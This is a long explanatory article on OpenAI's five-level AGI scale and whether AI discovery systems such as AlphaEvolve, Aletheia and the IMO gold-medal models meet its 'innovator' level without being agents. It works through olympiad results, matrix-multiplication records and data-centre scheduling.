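# Scientific discovery by AI systems that are not autonomous agents, and what it says about the "innovator" level of AGI

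## What OpenAI's scale means by an agent and an innovator

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has defined it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and in July 2024 it gave its employees a five-level scale for tracking progress towards it. Level 3 is "Agents" and level 4 is "Innovators". Since 2025, AI systems have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, improved algorithms, proposed biomedical hypotheses and solved famous open problems in mathematics. Many of them did so inside a fixed procedure, on problems that people had picked, and without the independence that level 3 seems to require. Either innovators arrived before reliable agents, or these results fall short of what level 4 means. The answer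 depends largely on the wording of the scale, which is brief and exists in more than one version.

### The five levels and their order

OpenAI's leaders presented the levels at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* first reported them two days later. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed all the definitions. The document differs slightly from Bloomberg's article.

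| Level | Name | OpenAI document, as listed by Axios | Bloomberg's article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving at the level of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
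| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | AI that can do the work of an organization |

In 2024, OpenAI placed itself at level 1, about to reach level 2. It said it might adjust the scale after feedback from employees, investors and its board. The reports mention no test for reaching any of the levels. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) points out that they also don't specify which level counts as AGI, which could be level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. OpenAI's terms have not become more precise since. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing before the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and closed the briefing by welcoming reporters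 to the AGI era.

The levels are numbered as if the abilities arrive in order, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said something close to this in September 2024, just after the company released its reasoning model o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports him saying that getting from level one to level two took a while, but that level two "enables level three relatively quickly". According to Tom's Guide's account of the same talk, *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, Altman said agents would then lead to systems that can innovate.

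None of these reports gives OpenAI's reasons for putting agents before innovators, but one plausible reason is that research takes a long time. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind white paper, describes discovery as a prolonged process of having ideas, exploring them, backtracking from unpromising ones, experimenting and validating. A system that loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to complete that process, so one would expect a system to become a dependable agent before it becomes an innovator.

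An early objection to the scale is that its five levels describe separate abilities, or separate uses of AI, and are not successive steps. Many people can work for days without supervision but could not solve a doctoral-level problem, so acting independently does not require level 2. Doing the work of an organization does not require it either, since grocery stores and taxi companies run without a PhD on the staff. By the same reasoning, a system might be able to innovate but not to work alone for several days, which would put it at level 4 but not at level 3. The scale that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed in November 2023 is less open to this objection because its levels are grades of performance. Goldman lists them as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and a superhuman system has by definition passed expert.

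The objection seems logically correct, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the abilities will appear in the numbered order because each one makes the next easier to build. Altman said roughly this about levels two and three. This forecast could prove wrong, and Goldman already thought in 2024 that OpenAI might skip a level or two.

### Three readings of "innovator"

The two wordings of level 4 differ over who does the inventing. An AI system that "aids in invention" helps someone else invent, while one that "comes up with new innovations" is itself the inventor. Both versions appeared in several reports, so it seems unlikely that the difference is just one reporter's paraphrase. Goldman, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, described AI that can aid in invention, while the technology site The Decoder described AI that can make new inventions. After Altman's September talk, Axios wrote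 that level 4 AI can help discover new information, and Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* described innovators as capable of new scientific discoveries.

On the assisting reading, AI reaches the innovator level when it helps people invent. This is a low bar, because a chatbot that finds a chemist the right paper has aided in invention, even if it can't reason at a doctoral level, let alone act for days. Level 4 then looks out of place near the top of the scale, unless OpenAI meant much more substantial help, and the document has no such qualification.

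On the producing reading, AI reaches the level when it produces new results itself. This standard is stricter, because the result has to be new and its central idea has to come from the system. But a mathematician may still pose the problem, and an engineer may build the machinery that keeps the system running.

A third and stricter reading, the originating reading, counts AI as an innovator only if it also chooses and frames the problems. The reported definitions do not contain this requirement, and Axios remarked at the time that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's refer to AI that acts on its own initiative. The reading is still worth considering because people often credit a human innovator above all with seeing that a question was worth asking. The position of level 4 also gives it some support, since the next level is the work of an organization, which includes deciding what to do.

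One argument against the originating reading is that scales researchers have since drawn up for AI-assisted research require less, even at their highest levels. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, reserves its highest degree of autonomy for a system that plans and runs experiments for hours to days. Even then, a researcher first supplies an idea or a well-posed question and an outline of the plan. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) class a result as "essentially autonomous" when the core mathematics comes from the AI without essential human intervention, and they include a paper whose original questions came from people. It may still be reasonable to require more of an innovator, since both scales describe tools for working researchers, who mostly want help with questions they already have.

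### Why a system called an agent may not be at the agent level

Nearly all these systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. This training also enables it to write code, reason in words and propose proofs. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, a fixed program that controls when the model is called, what input it gets and what happens to its output.

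Developers use the word "agent" for several arrangements of these parts. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a page for programmers, has the loosest definition, which covers any AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools that it can use to act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is stricter and excludes applications that contain an LLM but do not let it control the workflow. The LLM has to make the decisions, recognise when the work is complete, and be able to stop and hand control back to the user if something fails. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes much the same distinction between "workflows", which follow a path set in advance by code, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process.

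None of these definitions requires an agent to work for days, and neither does the one-line wording in OpenAI's document ("systems that can take actions"). The detail about several days comes from Bloomberg's article. It matters a lot because small failure rates compound over a long task. If a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the whole job succeeds only about 37% of the time. The reported definition of level 3 does not include the word "reliable", but it is hard to see how an unreliable system could usefully act for someone for several days.

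AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by varying and scoring them, shows that a system can be called an agent while being far from what OpenAI's scale means by one. Novikov and colleagues call it a "coding agent" in their title, but their diagram shows it as a loop of six lines of code. The scaffold draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with some others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from them, asks the LLM for a change to the code, and applies the change. Then it runs and scores the new program, stores the program and score in the database, and repeats. The LLM does its main work in one of the six lines. According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolutionary algorithm in the database, rather than the LLM, picks which earlier attempts to build on.

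A program called an evaluator automatically scores or checks each candidate solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. Suppose someone wants the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property. The evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. A person has to supply the evaluator and a starting program with markers showing which parts AlphaEvolve may change.

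AlphaEvolve is not an agent by the stricter of OpenAI's two definitions, and in Anthropic's terms it is a workflow. The LLM can still contribute a lot within its one step. It may rewrite hundreds of lines, or write a search procedure that goes on to find the answer. A run can also use a great deal of time and computing power, since scoring a single candidate may take around 100 compute-hours. But the loop is what keeps the run going. The LLM only has to make one good proposal now and then, among thousands, because the evaluator rejects the bad ones. This answers the argument that discovery must wait for dependable agents. If a scaffold can keep the work going and an evaluator can filter out errors, a model that would fail at a task lasting several days can still produce new results.

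Other systems are harder to classify. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues describe, follows a fixed procedure in which one component generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, repeating until the checker approves or the attempts run out. But Aletheia also searches the web and reads the literature as it works, so more of the details are left to its model than to AlphaEvolve's. OpenAI has since come closer to level 3 in a different way, with the automated "research intern" it has announced, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People direct the system and give it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This still doesn't quite meet Bloomberg's definition, which concerns how long the system itself can keep acting, because a fast system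 might finish several days of human work in an afternoon.

### Five questions to put to each case

Labels such as "agent" and "autonomous" are not very informative, so it helps to ask about each part of a discovery separately. Feng and colleagues took a step in this direction by grading AI-assisted mathematics separately for autonomy and significance. The five questions below make finer distinctions. They were written for this reference and do not come from OpenAI.

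1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who framed it?
3. Who decided the steps?
4. Who checked the result?
5. How new was it?

Choosing a problem and framing it are different jobs. Framing means turning a question into a precise task, with a space of candidates and a test of success. A mathematician may pose a question decades before somebody else frames it for a machine. The work of framing is easy to underrate. Feng and colleagues found that their model tended to read an ambiguous question in whatever way was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen at once that this wasn't the intended meaning. The originating reading requires the AI to have done both jobs, while the producing reading requires neither.

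Whether a result suggests that a system has reached the agent level depends partly on who decided the steps. If a scaffold written by people decided them, even an impressive result is no evidence that the system could have worked unsupervised.

Checking matters because a system that is usually wrong can still be productive if something reliably sorts its output. AlphaEvolve uses an evaluator for this. Proofs are increasingly checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant or whether the theorem is important. In Aletheia, a language model does the first check by reading ordinary prose. This is more flexible than Lean but much less certain, and people review the results afterwards.

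Feng and colleagues use five grades of significance: negligible novelty (fit for an olympiad or a student exercise), minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. Novelty is easy to misjudge because a solution may already be in an old paper, unnoticed, and a model may have absorbed it in training and reproduce it without attribution, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

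One result from Feng and colleagues satisfies the producing reading of level 4 but not the originating one. Feng and two other mathematicians had studied constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. They had worked out some examples but did not know how to find all of them in closed form. People therefore chose the problem, and the mathematicians' earlier paper had already made it precise. Aletheia found the general answer without human intervention, by repeatedly generating, checking and revising, and it used methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to those mathematicians. A human author then wrote the paper and took responsibility for its contents. Feng and colleagues grade the result as publishable research, two steps below a landmark. The result is no evidence that Aletheia could spend several days acting on anyone's behalf.

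## Gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for pre-university students. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from a silver-medal score to full marks. Each country sends a team of six, and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns very little. About half the contestants win a medal, and about 8% win gold.

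### From silver to full marks

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in 2024, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Both were specialised systems that worked in formal languages. Experts first had to translate the problems into languages such as Lean and afterwards translate the proofs back (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The computation took two to three days, far longer than the students had.

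*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes systems in which a model makes suggestions and a separate program does the strict reasoning. In formal proving, the model suggests steps and Lean verifies them. In the original AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points to add to a diagram, such as midpoints, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows.

The 2025 systems worked without such a program, starting from the problems as the students saw them and writing their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each scored 35 points that July, the first AI scores above the gold threshold according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Both solved Problems 1 to 5 and missed Problem 6.

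OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose model. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or mathematical software, and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. This model also worked within the students' time limit, and IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they used for the students.

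The first perfect scores by AI systems came in July 2026, from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social-media firm Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished, and set a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned any human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded its solutions. Its model did have a scaffold, which DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) describes as generating proofs recursively and using tools to evaluate and improve them.

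Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also scored 42, with no scaffold and no tools. Anthropic had the model write four independent proofs for each problem, with output capped at 256,000 tokens (fragments of words). A proof counted as correct only if all three language models on a panel accepted it, and all 24 proofs passed. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each seven out of seven. Gold required 29 points that year. An investor, Deedy Das, also tried the problems on four leading models, and AFP reports that all four scored 42. The contest is now too easy to distinguish between the best models.

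### How the 2025 systems reached gold

The companies only outlined their methods. Both systems relied on long reasoning, in which a model writes out its working, checks it and changes its approach before giving an answer. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, and said the approach was not specific to the task. His colleague Noam Brown mentioned new experimental techniques but didn't describe them.

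Luong and Lockhart report that Google prepared Deep Think for the IMO by training it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, giving it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and adding general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Deep Think also used parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before giving a final answer.

Making many attempts at a problem only helps if something can pick out a good one. The best-documented example comes from *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions. For the 2025 IMO, it had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and then judge them in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one was left. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and a perfect judge chooses among 32 independent attempts, the model will succeed about 97% of the time. In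 practice, attempts share mistakes and judges make errors. Even with the tournament, the models publicly available at the time scored below 40%. Neither company has said whether it used a tournament of this kind.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that reliability was the main achievement of the 2025 golds. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and no program could check a proof written in ordinary language, yet the five proofs contained no logical gaps. Agents also need reliability, but these systems showed it for only a few hours, on separate problems, and some of it may have come from repeated attempts before submission.

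Epoch AI was much less impressed by the difficulty of the problems the systems had solved. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates IMO problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 at 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and an earlier version of Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad.

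Problem 3, with a rating of 25, was the hardest problem the 2025 systems solved. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b<sup>a</sup> − f(b)<sup>f(a)</sup>. An obvious first step is to set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)<sup>f(n)</sup>, and since it also divides f(n)<sup>f(n)</sup>, it must divide nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next leads to most of the rest of the solution. The AI proofs followed this route with small variations, much as people's proofs do.

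The systems handled Problem 1 more awkwardly, even though it was the easiest for people. The problem is about covering a triangle of points with n lines. A person can see that when n is at least 4, one line has to run along a side of the triangle, and that removing that line and its points leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Both systems proved this step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suggests that they lacked spatial intuition and had to reason symbolically instead.

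So the 2025 golds were probably better evidence of reliability than of new abilities. The 2026 scores are harder to discount, because a perfect score includes the hardest problems in the set. Four of the six members of that year's second-place team lost points on Problem 3, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026).

### Problem 6 of 2025

The problem that neither system solved is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles must lie along the grid lines and cannot overlap.

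The natural first try is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Each row then has a strip to the left of the diagonal, a strip to the right, or both. Covering each strip with one tile takes 2n − 2 tiles for an n by n grid, which is 4,048 here.

Staggering the uncovered squares reduces the number of tiles. In a 4 by 4 grid, the uncovered squares can be the second in the first row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the fourth row. A 2 by 2 tile then covers the middle, and four tiles of two squares each fit around it in a pinwheel. That makes five tiles, compared with six when the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal.

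The pattern works for any grid whose side n is a perfect square, k². It uses (k − 1)² square tiles of side k, plus 4(k − 1) smaller rectangles along the edges, for a total of k² + 2k − 3, or n + 2√n − 3. Since 2,025 is 45 squared, the pattern uses 1,936 squares and 176 rectangles. That makes 2,112 tiles, a little over half the number in the first try.

Such a tiling is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. It proves that 2,112 tiles are enough but not that 2,111 are too few, which is the harder part of the problem. According to Epoch AI, no language model even arrived at the number 2,112 in 2025, although an OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model at least recognised that it didn't have the right answer.

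AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to improve a score, did find the tiling. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes the set-up, which mathematicians built after the contest. They asked for a program that takes any n and returns a tiling, and they wrote an evaluator that ran each program on a range of small and large grids. Programs scored better for using fewer tiles. Overlapping tiles brought an infinite penalty, but a row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares brought only a small one, so near misses scored better than hopeless attempts. The prompts often encouraged the model to look at the best tilings of small grids and extrapolate the pattern.

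AlphaEvolve reached the optimum for all perfect squares. Some of its programs built the right tiling directly, while others found it without any identifiable principle. Results for other values of n were inconsistent, which is unsurprising because the evaluator tested only perfect squares. This restriction made the task easier. Knowing the answer probably influenced the choice, although a contestant might also have noticed that 2,025 is a square.

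AlphaEvolve could not prove that no tiling does better. Its evaluator could count the tiles in a given tiling, but it could not score the claim that every possible tiling needs at least 2,112. MathArena's marking scheme gives the construction only one point out of seven, so AlphaEvolve would not have solved the contest problem, even though it found something that two gold-medal systems had missed. Its success is good evidence that a well-designed score can add a lot to a search, but it does little to show that AlphaEvolve is a better mathematician than those systems.

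### Why gold suggests level 2 and not level 4

The contest's organisers chose and framed the problems, and in 2024 experts framed them further by translating the statements into formal languages. From 2025 on, the systems decided most of the mathematical steps, in some cases within a procedure for generating and improving attempts. Claude Opus 5 decided all of them. People graded the proofs, with help from other models in Anthropic's case. Feng and colleagues give olympiad work their lowest grade for novelty.

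The results therefore fit level 2, human-level problem-solving. Nearly all contestants fall short of a perfect score, and many people with doctorates probably would too in the time allowed. But nobody learned a new theorem from the olympiad proofs, so they don't meet the producing reading of level 4, let alone the originating one. They don't obviously meet the assisting reading either, since nobody was trying to invent anything.

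One can reply that the proofs were new to the system. The organisers use new problems every year, and Claude Opus 5's training data stopped in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it cannot have memorised the solutions. Finding a proof takes the same reasoning whether or not a committee already has one, and the same output would have been a discovery if the committee had lost its solutions.

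This reply is right about the ability involved, and gives a good reason not to dismiss olympiad results as recall. But that ability alone doesn't qualify a system for level 4, because an innovation has to be new to other people as well. Otherwise every student who solves an unfamiliar exercise would be an innovator. Contestants also know that a solution exists, that it needs no university mathematics, and that a strong student can find it in about an hour and a half. A researcher lacks this information, and may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false or that needs a theory nobody has built yet.

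In mid-2026, olympiad skill carried over only partly to harder mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best model had solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a test the models had not seen before. The perfect olympiad scores came a month later. By then some models had also begun to solve open problems, which is much better evidence about level 4 than a medal is.

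## AlphaEvolve: evolving programs against a score

In May 2025, two months before an AI system first won olympiad gold, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had produced new results on open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses a kind of evolutionary search, varying programs and keeping the ones that score well. Its language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which are weak by the standards of late 2026. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

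### One pass through the loop

For the "What?", the user mainly supplies an evaluator, which may return several scores, and a starting program. The program has to run, but it can be very crude, with functions that only return a constant. The user can also add equations, advice or whole research papers.

AlphaEvolve then repeatedly samples earlier programs, asks an LLM for a change, and scores and stores the result. When picking programs, the scaffold has to balance improving the best ones against keeping the database varied, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. The prompt includes the programs' scores and outputs as well as their code. It can also include LLM-written instructions, which evolve in a separate database. Of the two models, Flash is fast and generates most of the ideas, while Pro occasionally generates better ones.

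The evaluator scores each new program in stages, starting with easy tests. Only promising programs go on to harder tests that take more compute. If the user wants a quality that is hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, another LLM can grade programs on it.

In the white paper's illustration, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The LLM's prompt includes the current version, which is 86.2% accurate, and an earlier one that was 79.6% accurate. The LLM suggests doubling the number of blocks in the network from three to six and switching to a different training algorithm, and it gives a reason for each change. Older evolutionary methods altered programs using hand-written rules, which are hard to design. An LLM is trained on a great deal of code, so more of its changes make sense.

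### What changed from FunSearch

Google DeepMind had already run this kind of loop in 2023, in a system called FunSearch, but on a much smaller scale.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| LLM samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of LLM | Small models, with no benefit from larger ones | Better models give better results |
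| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background material and feedback |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

Soon after the system's launch, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He was most impressed by the drop from millions of samples to thousands, and regarded most of the other changes as normal progress between versions. He doubted the claim about programming languages because he found no experiments outside Python. He seems to have overlooked one, since the white paper describes edits to a circuit in the hardware language Verilog.

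FunSearch evolved programs that build an object directly, for example by placing points according to a rule. AlphaEvolve can do this too, but for many mathematical problems Novikov and colleagues had it evolve programs that search for the object. Each new program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. This makes good use of the LLM, because a single reply can start a search through a huge number of candidates. Early programs came to specialise in making large gains from a random start, and later ones in fine-tuning constructions that were already nearly optimal. Several programs in succession often contributed to the final object.

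Novikov and colleagues suspect that building an object directly works better when it is highly symmetric, since a short rule can describe it, and that searching for it works better when it is irregular. The user's choice between the two is one of the less visible parts of the "What?".

They also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and sphere packing, with three runs for each setting. On both tasks, results got worse when the LLM always saw the same starting program instead of earlier successes to build on, and when the prompt left out the background material. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when AlphaEvolve could change only one function, when it used only a small model, and when the LLM-written instructions did not evolve. So the loop and the LLM both mattered, but these tests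 compare AlphaEvolve only with weaker versions of itself, not with the simpler baselines that other researchers tried later.

### Records in mathematics

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the more than 50 mathematical problems in the white paper and beat it on about 20%. Many of the constructions it matched may already have been optimal. Davis counted 13 problems with better solutions, seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* later extended the work to 67 problems.

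The improvements vary widely in size. When packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, AlphaEvolve cut the larger hexagon's side length from 4.000 to 3.942. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The result that drew the most attention concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, beating the previous record of 592. The best proven upper limit that Davis cites is 868, so the true number could still be far higher.

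Davis wasn't sure how much mathematicians would care about one more sphere. The arrangement of 592 had come from a study of geometric symmetries, which he thought was more likely to lead to further results. The 11-dimensional case took up only one paragraph of that 26-page paper. His criticism seems fair, because a list of 593 positions proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't explain why or help much with other dimensions. The record is still a new mathematical fact, and anyone can check it by calculating the distances between the spheres.

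Davis also pointed out that Google had published problem statements only for the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record. Readers could not tell, for example, whether it had tried the kissing problem in other dimensions and failed.

### Improvements to Google's own computers

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, where even a small gain is worth a lot of money. One task was to choose a machine for each job in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, those processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

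−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other considerations.

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c equals m. The formula therefore tends to give higher scores to machines on which the job would use equal fractions of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, since c and m are both one half. A machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores lower, at −3.25, because the job would leave it with a lot of memory but few processors.

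Engineers tested the formula in a simulator and on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it across Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is probably the clearest practical result, because Google measured the gain in actual use and people can read the formula and see why it works.

AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The operation ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to the white paper, this saved several months of engineering time, but Novikov and colleagues wrote in the launch announcement that it saved weeks. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of attention, the central operation in most LLMs, by 32%.

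The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

### Why 48 multiplications beat 49

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 goes back to Volker Strassen, who in 1969 reduced the number for 2 by 2 matrices from eight to seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his seven products, where a and b are the entries of the two matrices:

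- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the answer. The top right entry is p₁ + p₂, which simplifies to the correct value, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The bottom left is p₃ + p₆, the top left is p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂, and the bottom right is p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃.

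In every product the a's come before the b's, so Strassen's method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices this way takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total.

A method for 4 by 4 matrices extends to larger ones in the same way. If it uses r multiplications at each level, multiplying two matrices of side n = 4<sup>k</sup> takes r<sup>k</sup> multiplications, or n raised to the power log₄ r. This exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48. The savings grow slowly with matrix size, reaching about 10% at side 1,024, where the old method takes about 282 million multiplications and the new one takes 255 million.

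AlphaEvolve broke a 56-year-old record for one particular matrix size, but its exponent of 2.792 was far from the best known. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), mathematicians had already reached 2.371339 by refining a different approach. Davis calls the algorithms behind such exponents completely impractical, because they help only on impossibly large matrices. But even among methods for small matrices, 2.792 was not a record. Dumas and colleagues mention an older method by Smirnov that multiplies a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 6 one in 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.774.

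The search was difficult because it had to find 2,304 numbers that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. Each of the 48 products needs 16 coefficients for the first matrix, 16 for the second, and 16 for its contributions to the entries of the answer. People gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each evolved version from many random starts and scored it by the fewest products it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients to the nearest whole number or half, so that any solution would be exact.

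Over 15 rounds of changes, the LLMs rewrote much of the program. They added random noise to help it explore, a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers, and a schedule that varied the penalty's strength during a run. Most of these techniques are familiar in machine learning, and the LLMs' contribution was to choose and combine them. The resulting programs set records for the fewest multiplications at 14 matrix sizes, but only matched the known results for 3 by 3 matrices (23 multiplications) and 5 by 5 matrices (93).

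### Earlier claims to 48 or fewer

Some people objected that mathematicians had known methods with 48 or fewer multiplications for decades. This is true. Shmuel Winograd's method, which the blog post *Matrix multiplication update* calls "little-known", also takes 48. It depends on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The product a₁a₂ uses only entries from one row of the first matrix, so it can be calculated once and reused across that row of the result. Similarly, b₁b₂ can be calculated once for each column. A 4 by 4 product has 16 entries with two such pairs each, and each pair takes one further multiplication, which makes 32. The row products add eight and the column products another eight, for a total of 48. According to a contributor to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a discussion on the forum MaplePrimes, Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in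 1970 for any number system that allows division by 2.

But Winograd's identity works only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. That holds for numbers but not for matrices, so these methods cannot be extended to larger matrices by treating blocks as entries, as Strassen's can. The white paper mentions this in a footnote. The objection therefore refutes the simpler claim that nobody could multiply 4 by 4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, but not the claim Novikov and colleagues made.

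A November 2024 paper by Igor Kaporin is a more serious challenge to AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. Dumas and colleagues note that it announced a similar result, also with complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1), six months before AlphaEvolve's launch. The two methods seem to be different. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), by the same three authors, reports that Kaporin's method needs complex numbers, as Moran, Schwartz and Yuan showed in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026). AlphaEvolve's method can work without them, so it isn't just Kaporin's in another form. It is also unlikely that an LLM reproduced the solution from memory, since the coefficients came from a numerical search. Still, AlphaEvolve's claim is less secure than the launch made it seem, although Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4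 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits it with the first such method.

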